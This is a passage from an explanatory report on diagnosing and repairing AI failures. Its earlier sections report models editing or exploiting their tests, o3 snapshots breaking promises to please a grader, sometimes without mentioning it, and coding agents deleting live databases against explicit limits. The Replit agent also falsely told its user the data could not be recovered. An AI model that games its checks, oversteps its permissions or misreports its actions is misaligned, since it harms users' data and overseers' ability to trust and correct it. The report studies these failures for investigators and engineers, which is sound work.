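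Released models also cheat in evaluations. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The model hid code that exposed information about the task's secret tests in its intermediate submissions. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

If an agent could read or change the tests, passing them is weak evidence that its code works. An investigator can run the submitted code against three sets of tests: the test files as the agent left them, an untouched copy of the originals, and new tests of the same requirements.

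| Tests as the agent left them | Original tests | New tests | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | Fail | The agent changed the tests to accept bad code |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | The code fits the original tests but not the full requirements |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | The code probably works, and the cause lies elsewhere |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | The agent couldn't do the task |

The key-value store that stopped storing anything would fall in the second row. Logs are still necessary, since an agent may have edited a test because the test itself was wrong.

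Reward hacking is a specification failure when judged by the training reward, which the agent earned by passing tests rather than by writing working code. A customer who asked for working code would reasonably say that the agent failed at its task. Both descriptions are accurate, but the developer is better placed than the customer to change the training reward, so a report on the failure should include what the reward was and how the model exploited it.

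### Goal misgeneralisation

A model can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Højmark and colleagues cite a well-known example in which a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, both goals earn the same reward, so training does not favour either one. When the coin is moved elsewhere, the agent runs skilfully past it.

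The skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgeons' ink marks made a similar mistake. So did a pneumonia classifier, also cited by Højmark and colleagues, that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray.

An investigator can distinguish goal misgeneralisation from reward hacking by scoring the harmful behaviour with the original training reward. The coin agent earns nothing for running past the coin, so the reward was correct and the agent learned the wrong goal from it, which is a robustness failure. Editing the tests is reward hacking, because the flawed reward gives that behaviour a full score.

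The score doesn't show whether the agent had the wrong goal or lacked skill. To find out, the investigator has to test it in situations where the suspected goals call for different actions. In a game where the agent is meant to get a coin, for example, the investigator can place the coin on the left, in the middle and above a ledge. If the agent runs right every time, it has probably learned to run right rather than to get the coin. If it heads for the coin but keeps falling off the ledge, it has learned the intended goal but lacks skill.

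Separating the reward from the training examples is more useful than treating both as the specification, because the developers would have to change the levels here and could leave the reward alone. One can object that the levels were part of the specification, since the developers specified "get to the right" by never putting the coin anywhere else. That is a fair criticism of their choice of levels, but counting training examples as part of the specification would turn every case of distribution shift into a specification failure, including a cancer app trained on too few pictures of dark skin.

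### Models that learn to please their grader

A model may write good code because users want it or because the program that scores its work (the grader) rewards it. As long as the grader rewards good code, the two motives produce the same behaviour. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call the second tendency reward-seeking and define it as how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

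#### How the researchers measured it

They changed the model's beliefs and observed whether its behaviour followed. For one experiment they generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained two copies of a model on them. The documents for one copy described a grader that prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the Python language, and users who prefer ordinary loops. The documents for the other copy swapped these preferences. If *R* is the proportion of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is:

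gap = *R*(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − *R*(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preferences over the users'. The two must conflict because a model that reads only about the grader's preferences may infer that users share them, and follow them to please users. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test.

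To check the method, they trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method generally identified whom each model had been trained to please, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers think that model had learned its preference less firmly.

#### What happened during o3's training

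They then applied the method to four snapshots from the o3 run. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the gap changed much less. This makes it unlikely that later snapshots were just better at absorbing the documents.

In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. One set of documents stated that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set reversed this. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

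| Snapshot | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so testing only under that condition would have suggested that training had improved the model. The result was similar in a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports.

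Reward hacking and reward-seeking also seem to be connected. In short programming tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 points for the Redwood-trained version that edited its tests. For Kimi K2.5, the other model Redwood used, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

This is strong evidence about one training run, but it covers mostly short tasks and snapshots without safety training, so the percentages don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in other ways. The researchers had to adjust their method extensively to get reliable results, so a small gap in another model could just reflect a poor set-up.

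#### What this means for an investigation

A model that learns to please its grader can show either kind of failure. If the grader rewards the wrong behaviour, the model meets a faulty specification. If the grader rewarded the right behaviour but is absent in real use, the failure is goal misgeneralisation, because the model learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

A replay of a failure should look as much like the original job as possible, because a model that behaves well when it expects a grade may not repeat the failure in an obvious test. Reading the model's written reasoning helps but will miss some cases of reward-seeking. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two snapshots of o3 mentioned the grader in 30–32% of runs but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so in at least 7% of runs the model acted for the grader without mentioning it.

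### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a language model's error changes from one run to the next. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how much individual results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0 (the model makes the same mistake every time) to 1 (its mistakes follow no pattern).

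#### A worked example

Two agents each attempt ten tasks many times. Agent A always fails three of them and always succeeds at the rest. Agent B fails each of the ten 30% of the time. Counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0, the correct result is always 0, and squared error gives:

| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, each of the three failed tasks | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
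| A, average over ten tasks | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B, every task | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0.3 | 0.21 ÷ 0.3 = 0.7 |

Both agents have an error of 0.3, but their failures need different investigations. One rerun of a failed task will reproduce agent A's failure. Agent B will succeed in 70% of reruns, and five reruns in a row will all succeed about 17% of the time. Developers who report that a failure "could not be reproduced" should therefore say how many times they reran the task. If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, a developer needs about 300 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

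Variance shares need careful interpretation when systems have different error rates. If a system fails a task with probability *p*, the variance share is *p*(1 − *p*)/*p*, or 1 − *p*. If agent B improved until it failed each task only 1% of the time, its variance share would rise to 0.99 even though it had become much safer.

#### What the study found

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of several sizes. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark, and questions about AI safety. They used a different formula for error on the multiple-choice questions, but report that other formulas gave similar patterns.

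The models' errors became less consistent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were about as accurate but noticeably less consistent, which suggests that task difficulty doesn't fully explain the drop in consistency.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their remaining errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, larger models' errors tended to be less consistent, though this trend was noisy. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance, as expected from statistical theory. An agent can rarely do this with actions in the world, because it usually can't undo one attempt before making the next.

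The study concludes that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion is reasonable for tasks with clear correct answers. The evidence is weaker for open-ended work, where the researchers could measure how much answers varied but not how far they were from a correct one.

#### Why this is a different distinction

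It is tempting to equate bias with specification failure and variance with robustness failure, but the two distinctions are separate.

| | Same failure every time | Failure in some runs |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness failure | A cancer app always misses a certain lesion on dark skin | A coding agent that usually fixes a bug sometimes breaks the program |
| Specification failure | A hospital algorithm always gives a patient with low expected costs a low score | A model rewarded for passing tests edits them in a third of its runs |

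Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and the difference between that objective and what the developers intended. Only the second is a specification failure. They believe their own tasks had no significant fault of that kind, so their results mostly compare consistent robustness failures with inconsistent ones and can't show that specification failures are rare. They worry that where the objective is wrong, the second part would come to account for most of the error as models improve, because the other parts would shrink.

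### Agents that delete live data

Agents can turn a single bad run into a serious accident. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur who was trying out the agent. In April 2026 another agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes how the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the data.

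| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The job | An experiment in building software with an agent | A routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing |
| Stated limits | A freeze on all changes, and no action without human approval | Rules against guessing and against destructive commands nobody had requested |
| How the agent had access | The development agent could change the live database | It found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file |
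| What it deleted | Records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies | The live database and the backups stored with it |
| Recovery | Lemkin restored the data | Railway restored the data after PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup |

When asked, both agents produced a confession that listed the rules they had broken. These confessions are poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of an action without any record of what led to it. The Replit agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data by rolling back the database. The command logs and the text in the agent's context at the time are much better evidence.

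#### Rerunning the agent

None of the published accounts reports a rerun, so we can't tell whether either deletion was rare or something the agent would do nearly every time. A safe rerun needs the same model version, tool, rules and files, with a fake database in place of the real one. The benchmark in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) would be a good template. It runs each task in a sealed container, simulates the outside services, and uses a script to compare the state before and after the task.

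If the agent deletes the fake database in 25 of 30 runs, the fault is easy to study. If it never does so in 30 runs, the true rate could still be nearly 10%, which would be intolerable for an agent with access to live data.

#### Varying the instruction

Next, the investigator changes only the wording of the instruction. If the agent stops deleting data when the instruction clearly states the limit, the original instruction was incomplete, and the missing limit probably contributed to the accident. If the agent deletes data despite a clear prohibition, it has failed to follow its instructions, which is a robustness failure.

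Ji and colleagues tested AI agents on 69 kinds of software maintenance, such as deleting old files or restarting a service, using 32 versions of each instruction that differed in how clearly they stated the action, the target and the possible damage. Depending on the agent and model, 55.8% to 67.8% of runs affected the wrong thing or went further than necessary, though the paper's introduction gives these figures as shares of only the runs in which the agent acted. Vague targets were the main reason agents acted on the wrong thing, and signs that a mistake would cause serious damage did little to stop them from acting. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, since only two of the 32 versions fully stated both the action and the target.

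In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some passwords, with and without a paragraph on what the agent was allowed to do. Removing the paragraph raised the rate of unauthorised actions by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 0% to 17.1%. The published statistics fit 13 cases out of 76 without the paragraph, so the true rate with it could be as high as about 4%. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent given a list of limits may just follow the list, so its good behaviour doesn't show that it can work out sensible limits for itself.

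On the reported facts, the Replit deletion was a robustness failure, because the agent had clear instructions to change nothing. The PocketOS deletion is harder to classify. Ji and colleagues treat it as a case where an instruction didn't enforce its intended limits, while Crane says the agent broke explicit rules. The rule the agent quoted about destructive commands refers to git, a tool for managing versions of code. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the agent violated the rule's purpose but arguably not its wording. Rerunning the job with a rule against deleting any data would show whether the wording mattered.

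#### Checking permissions

The third test changes what the agent is able to do. In Qu and colleagues' study, agents took unauthorised actions in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model, when they used three tools that let them act fairly freely. In OpenHands, which asks before continuing, they did so in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the tool, so an investigator who reruns the same model in a different tool could easily reach the wrong conclusion. Like other human checks, approval requests work only if people review them carefully. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude Code's users approve 93% of requests, although most of those requests may be harmless.

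At PocketOS, the token was meant for managing web addresses but could delete anything in the account. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but admits that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. An investigator could settle much of this by creating a token the same way on the version of the site from that time.

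Railway's software also deleted volumes immediately when a program requested it, although people using the website had 48 hours to cancel a deletion. The software worked as designed, but the design assumed that whoever sent an authorised command meant it. This was a specification failure in Railway's system, whatever one concludes about the agent. If the agent had used a token with narrower permissions, its bad decision would have produced an error message, and with a 48-hour delay PocketOS could have reversed the deletion.

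## Repairing a system that fails at its task

The fastest repairs for a robustness failure, such as narrower permissions at PocketOS, limit the damage the model's errors can do without changing the model. Slower repairs change the model. A deployer will often need both, because a restriction can protect people during the months it takes engineers to collect data and retrain the model. The times in this table are approximate.

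| Repair | Time | Main cost | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the conditions of use | Hours | People lose the service in those conditions | Logs show no use outside the limits, and the errors stop |
| Send uncertain cases to people | Days | Staff time and delay | Errors fall across all cases, including those that people decide |
| Add an independent check | Weeks | Engineering work and false stops | The check catches failures the model missed |
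| Collect data from the failing conditions | Months | Finding and labelling cases | Errors in those conditions fall as the data grow |
| Retrain | Days to months | Computing, group labels and sometimes average accuracy | The new version does better on fresh cases and no worse elsewhere |
| Monitor | Continuous | Labels, staff and false alarms | The alarm goes off when engineers introduce a known change |

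### Restricting use

In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles after its cars drove into freeway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). The simplest protection against this fault is to keep the cars off freeways, which makes some trips slower. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that Waymo said its service was running normally on surface streets.

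A restriction works only if someone or something can reliably tell when it applies. Freeways are on the map, so a car can easily avoid them. A rule against using an app on blurred photographs is harder to enforce, because the app needs a way to measure blur. A warning in a manual is weaker still, because users may not follow it. Some police forces, for example, left face-recognition software on its default threshold.

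Restrictions can also be unfair. Withdrawing a skin-cancer app from people with dark skin would protect them from false reassurance, but would leave them without a service that others still have. The restriction may be right for a few months, but it's a poor permanent repair.

### Referring uncertain cases to people

Many models attach a confidence score to each answer, so a deployer can let the model decide the cases where its confidence is high and send the rest to a person. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give the standard definition of such a model, which answers if its confidence is at least a threshold τ and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct.

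Suppose a model makes 80 errors in 1,000 cases, or 8%. The deployer refers the 200 cases the model is least certain about, which contain 48 of the errors. That leaves 32 errors in the remaining 800 cases, or 4%. Referring 200 cases at random would have removed only about 16 errors and left the rate at 8%. With a perfect confidence score, all 80 errors would have been among the 200 cases referred.

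The 4% error rate covers only the 800 cases that the model decides. If people get 10% of the other 200 wrong, the whole process makes 52 errors in 1,000 cases, a clear improvement. If they get 25% wrong, it makes 82, slightly more than the model made alone. The investigator should therefore measure errors across all 1,000 cases, especially since human reviewers can be overloaded or too trusting.

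Rescaling an overconfident model's scores can make "90% sure" mean right 90% of the time, but Rabanser and Papernot show that this does little to improve which cases are referred to people, because it rarely changes the order of the cases. A system that refers its 200 lowest-scoring cases will usually refer the same 200 after rescaling. Changing which cases go to people requires a score that ranks them better, for example one that combines the answers of several models.

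#### When the model is confidently wrong

Referral depends on the model being less sure when it is wrong, which may stop being true under distribution shift. In this table, the same model is used in a clinic with unfamiliar equipment and makes 200 errors in 1,000 cases.

| Situation | Errors in 1,000 cases | Errors among the 200 referred | Errors in the other 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cases | 80 (8%) | 48 | 32 (4%) |
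| New clinic, confidence unrelated to correctness | 200 (20%) | 40 | 160 (20%) |
| New clinic, wrong answers more confident than right ones | 200 (20%) | 30 | 170 (21%) |

In the last row, referral makes the remaining answers slightly worse. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports this pattern in models that analyse satellite images. As the researchers degraded the images, the gain from setting aside the least confident 10% of answers fell to zero, and became negative for the most overconfident models. Missing information can have a similar effect. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that the confidence of Google's Gemini changed only modestly when researchers gave it a third as many frames from a video.

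#### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A second signal can catch some confident errors. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called features, before producing an answer. A detector can measure how far a new input's features lie from those of the training cases and flag any input farther away than, say, 99% of ordinary ones. *Explicit Abstention Knobs* cites 2025 work in which combining this distance with the model's own outputs made referral more robust to shift. But *ShiftGuard* (2026) notes that the best signal varies with the classifier, so a deployer has to test several.

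Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, suggest that such a detector could warn an operator or trigger a fail-safe, but that people will stop paying attention if it raises too many false alarms. With 10,000 cases a day, the 99% threshold produces about 100 false alarms. If 20 inputs are unfamiliar and the detector catches 18 of them, only 15% of the alerts are genuine.

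The investigator should test a detector on the inputs from the accident and other unfamiliar inputs that were not used to set the threshold. Even a good detector won't help when the inputs look normal but the correct answers have changed.

### Adding independent checks

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend relying as little as possible on the AI component and surrounding it with simpler "guards" that check its behaviour while it runs. For example, if a model recommends drug doses, a fixed rule can block any dose above the safe maximum for the patient's weight. The rule doesn't have to calculate the best dose. Engineers can verify a rule like that thoroughly, which they can't do for a large trained model.

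More testing can't replace the guard either if failures must be extremely rare. Bloomfield and Rushby write that critical systems typically must fail less than once in a billion uses. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion uses without a failure.

Guards are harder to build for systems that have to perceive their surroundings. A guard that stops a car from hitting pedestrians must also detect pedestrians, and may need machine learning to do so. Suppose the main system and the guard each miss one pedestrian in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss one pedestrian in 10,000. If the guard misses half of the pedestrians the main system misses, perhaps because engineers trained both on similar pictures, both miss one in 200. Giving the guard a different kind of sensor, such as radar, makes shared errors less likely.

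An investigator should test a guard on the main system's recorded failures, because accuracy on ordinary cases is weak evidence that the guard will catch the main system's errors. The investigator should also count how often the guard stops the system unnecessarily and check that the guard was switched on, since Uber had turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking before the Tempe crash.

### Collecting data from the failing conditions

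*WILDS* (2020) provides the best evidence that new data can repair failures caused by distribution shift. It is a benchmark of ten data sets with shifts that occur in practice, such as photographs from new cameras and tissue samples from new hospitals. One task was to find heads of wheat in pictures of fields. Models scored 49.6% on pictures from unfamiliar places, but 63.3% when the training data included examples from those places, so the difficulty of the pictures doesn't fully explain the lower score.

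An unequal mix of training data may work nearly as well as equal numbers from every group, which developers often assume they need and which can be very expensive to collect. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, tested this with a mathematical model of a classifier and four groups. They calculated the average of the four groups' accuracies for 117,649 mixes of training data. An equal mix gave 92.1%, but the best tenth of the mixes all reached about 91.8% or more, and some of those were very unequal.

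They also used the slope of the accuracy formula to find which change in the mix would help most. For a skin-cancer app, the four groups might be cancers and harmless spots on light and dark skin. The developer could add whichever kind of picture raises accuracy fastest, instead of aiming for 25% of each. The formula assumes that features follow bell-shaped distributions. Real data only approximate these, but experiments on images and text supported the main conclusions.

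A developer can check whether more data would help by training on a quarter, half and then all of the new data. It probably will if errors for the affected group are still falling at the last step. If they have levelled off, the cause may lie elsewhere. *WILDS* describes such a case, in which models were trained on records of New York police stops to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. The models did worse for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, although these groups made up more than 90% of the stops. Training specifically on the groups for which they did worst didn't reduce the disparities. The researchers suspect that the records were noisier for those groups, possibly because of biased policing.

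### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average penalty for errors, or loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the largest group loss instead:

min over θ of max over *g* of E[ℓ(θ) | group *g*]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *g* for a group and ℓ for the loss. The two methods can prefer different models:

| | Loss in group A (95% of cases) | Loss in group B (5%) | Average loss | Largest group loss |
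|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Model 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

Ordinary training favours model 1 and group DRO favours model 2. The group DRO algorithm gives each group a weight *w* and raises the weights of groups with high losses. After each batch of cases, it multiplies each *w* by exp(ηℓ), where ℓ is the group's loss and η is a small step size, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (Johnny, Guda and colleagues, 2026) used η = 0.01. With model 1's losses, 100 updates would move the weights of A and B from 50% each to 31% and 69%. As the model improves on B, B's loss falls and its weight grows more slowly.

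#### How it compares with ordinary training

Group DRO outperformed ordinary training on only one of the ten *WILDS* data sets, CivilComments, where the task is to identify toxic comments. The table compares CivilComments with two other data sets for which the researchers also tried adding data from the test conditions.

| Data set | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Ordinary training with data from the test conditions |
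|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, worst group | 56.0% | 70.0% | Not tested |
| Satellite images of land use, worst region | 32.3% | 30.8% | 48.6% |
| Microscope images of cells | 29.9% | 23.0% | 39.8% |

The likely reason is that every group in CivilComments also appeared in the training data, while the other data sets involved new places, times or laboratory batches. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that group DRO cannot protect a group that is absent from training. A developer with no pictures of dark skin therefore has to collect some before group DRO can help.

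Group DRO does better in more recent results when the groups are known. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) compares worst-group accuracy across several benchmarks. Its stronger version of ordinary training runs for longer and, for images, also uses altered copies.

| Data set | Ordinary training | Stronger ordinary training | Group DRO |
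|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird types) | 69.1% | 77.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 57.6% | 66.5% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 66.4% | 66.5% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 69.4% | 70.0% |

On CivilComments, better ordinary training nearly matches group DRO, so part of group DRO's advantage in 2020 came from comparing it with a weak baseline. Its advantage on the other three datasets is large, but Waterbirds favors such methods because most of its water birds appear against water, so a model can learn the background instead of the bird.

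Group DRO needs a group label for every training case, which many companies don't have and may not be allowed to collect. Another method keeps the features from ordinary training and retrains only the last layer, on a small set of cases with group labels. It did about as well as group DRO on Waterbirds (92.9%), CelebA (88.3%) and CivilComments (70.1%), and slightly worse on MultiNLI (74.7%). To and colleagues' own method doesn't require group labels. Without them, it reached 94.1% on Waterbirds but fell short of group DRO on the other three datasets.

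There is less evidence from medicine. Johnny and colleagues trained models to detect COVID-19 in chest scans from four hospitals and scored them by F1, which counts both missed cases and false alarms. Ordinary training with class weights scored 0.804, a loss that emphasises difficult cases scored 0.827, and group DRO with a penalty on very unequal group weights scored 0.835. All four hospitals were in the training data, so the result doesn't show how well the model would work at a fifth.

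In a second task, the researchers had only five training scans of women with squamous cell lung cancer. The F1 score for this group rose from 0.25 with ordinary training to 0.64 with group DRO, but it was only 0.38 with a slightly weaker penalty and 0.32 with a stronger one. Such large swings suggest that a few scans decided the result. The researchers also reported the result on the same scans they used to compare the settings.

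*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) cites findings that robust training methods do little against real shifts in tabular data, such as loan or benefit records. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) concludes that improving accuracy on familiar data is likely to improve accuracy on shifted data.

Better starting models and adaptation have also helped systems work in new places. On wildlife photographs from unfamiliar cameras, *WILDS* reported scores of 31.0 for ordinary training and 23.9 for group DRO. *Proposal2Adapter* (2026) reported 35.2 for ordinary fine-tuning of a newer model and 39.2 for a method that adjusts the model to each new camera. The set-ups differ somewhat, but these results give little reason to choose group DRO for this kind of shift.

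#### What robustness costs

Robust training can reduce average performance. In a simulation from *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026), a group made up 5% of the training data and 20% of the test data. Robust methods could improve results for the worst-served group while making the overall result somewhat worse.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, explain this trade-off for a related method, which prepares for any shift up to a chosen size *r*. They prove an upper limit on the extra error in the new setting:

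extra error ≤ *L* × (the part of the shift beyond *r*) + (a penalty that grows with *r*) + (a remainder that doesn't depend on *r*)

*L* measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the data. If *r* is too small, the real shift falls outside the protected range. If it is too large, the model loses accuracy because it was trained for shifts that never occur. Choosing *r* well requires some knowledge of the shift, which is another reason to compare the accident's inputs with the training data before retraining. The developer should also train a strong ordinary model and compare the two models on fresh cases from the affected group.

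### Retesting after every update

An update can fix one fault and introduce another. Suppose a new version raises accuracy from 92% to 93% on 1,000 cases by correcting 30 errors and making 20 new ones. If 15 of the new errors fall in a group of 50 people, the update has seriously harmed that group even though overall accuracy rose. Engineers should run both versions on the same cases and examine every answer that changed from right to wrong.

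Tests of the repaired system should include the inputs from the accident, the original test set, and new examples of the conditions in which it failed, kept out of training. The new examples are needed because a model trained on recordings of an accident at a closed road can learn to handle those recordings and still fail at other closed roads.

In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles after cars entered closed freeway lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A second recall concerned cars that didn't stay stopped for police hand signals. The freeway recall resembles the one in June, but the closures may have been of a different kind, so it doesn't prove that the June repair failed. An investigator could replay the June recordings through the current software. If the software fails on them, the repair never worked or a later release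 undid it. If it handles them but fails on the new closures, the repair was too narrow.

### Monitoring for drift

Conditions can change again after a successful repair. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of the field, distinguishes two ways to monitor for this. One is to track the system's errors, which measures performance directly but requires correct answers that may arrive months later. Tracking its inputs instead avoids the need for those answers, but may flag harmless changes.

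A common measure of change in the inputs is the population stability index (PSI). The monitor divides a quantity such as age into bins, then compares each bin's share of the training data, *p*, with its share of recent data, *q*:

PSI = sum over all bins of (*q* − *p*) × ln(*q*/*p*)

Identical shares give a score of zero, and many companies set an alarm at 0.2. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested that threshold for 30 simulated days on census records in which nothing had changed. It also tested the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The table shows the average number of days with a false alarm.

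| Records per day | PSI above 0.2 | KS test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 |

Small samples cause most false alarms. With ten bins, chance alone produces an average population stability index (PSI) of roughly 9 divided by the number of records. For 50 records that is 0.18, almost enough to set off the alarm. A small clinic should therefore pool several days of data or use another test.

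A monitor that raises few false alarms may also detect very little. When Singh shifted people's ages in the data by up to 20 years, the KS test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the affected days, while another method with hardly any false alarms missed almost everything. This test covered one data set and one kind of drift, so deployers should introduce a known change into their own data and check whether the monitor detects it.

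Checking a system repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 independent daily checks. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a monitor that avoids this problem. People label a few cases in each batch, an automatic grader labels many more, and the monitor calculates a cautious low estimate of the error rate so far. It raises an alarm only when that estimate exceeds a fixed limit. If each batch has enough labels, the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, however often anyone checks.

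Someone also has to act on the alarm. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at workshops run by the US standards agency NIST said it was often unclear what should happen after a monitor finds an anomaly. A deployer can settle this in advance by attaching an action to each threshold. For the cancer app, a PSI above 0.2 might lead doctors to label 200 recent pictures. If the app then finds fewer than 85% of cancers in any group, it would refer everyone in that group to a doctor until engineers have found the cause.

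### When better accuracy makes the harm worse

All these repairs are for systems that have the right task. If a system predicts a bad proxy, more data and better accuracy make it reproduce the harm more reliably. *WILDS* describes the biased outcome variable of the hospital algorithm that predicted cost as a problem unrelated to distribution shift.

Suppose a Black patient and a White patient are equally ill, but the White patient will cost $1,800 more next year, close to the average gap that Obermeyer and colleagues found. A hospital has one place in its care programme and gives it to the patient with the higher predicted cost. If the predictions have independent, bell-shaped errors, their accuracy determines how often the White patient gets the place:

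| Typical error in each prediction (standard deviation) | How often the White patient gets the place |
|---|---|
| $3,000 | 66% |
| $1,000 | 90% |
| None | 100% |

The rough model sometimes chose the Black patient by mistake, and better training removes those mistakes. Group DRO wouldn't help, because it would only improve cost predictions for the group with the worst ones. A drift monitor that tracks errors in predicted cost wouldn't help either, because those errors would be shrinking.

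A developer can avoid this by scoring the old and new versions against a direct measure of illness before releasing the update. If the new version predicts cost better but is no better at finding the sickest patients, the developer needs to change the label rather than train further on cost.

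## Repairing a system that was given the wrong task

Repairing a specification failure requires changing the system's task or what people do with its output. The possible repairs range from retraining the model on a new label to taking the system out of use. This table lists them from the smallest change to the largest.

| Repair | When it is enough | Sign that it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Change the label | The purpose is sound, and someone can measure it more directly | The new scores also disagree with an independent measure of what matters |
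| Add a penalty or constraint | The objective is right but leaves out a harm that the developer can measure | The measured harm falls, but complaints and surveys don't improve |
| Change the decision that follows the score | The score is accurate, and the harm comes from the threshold or the consequence | The score still puts the wrong people first |
| Change who sets the objective | The people in charge know about the harm and accept it, or the people affected had no say | The new participants can comment but can't change anything |
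| Withdraw the system | No version does better than a realistic alternative, or the purpose itself is unacceptable | The process that replaces it causes the same harm |

### Changing the label

Relabelling means training the model to predict a different outcome, as Obermeyer and colleagues did for the hospital algorithm. The developer starts with the decision that the score supports, such as who gets a dedicated nurse, and lists the recorded outcomes that could guide it. The developer then trains a model to predict each outcome and compares the models on a measure that none of them was trained on, such as blood test results.

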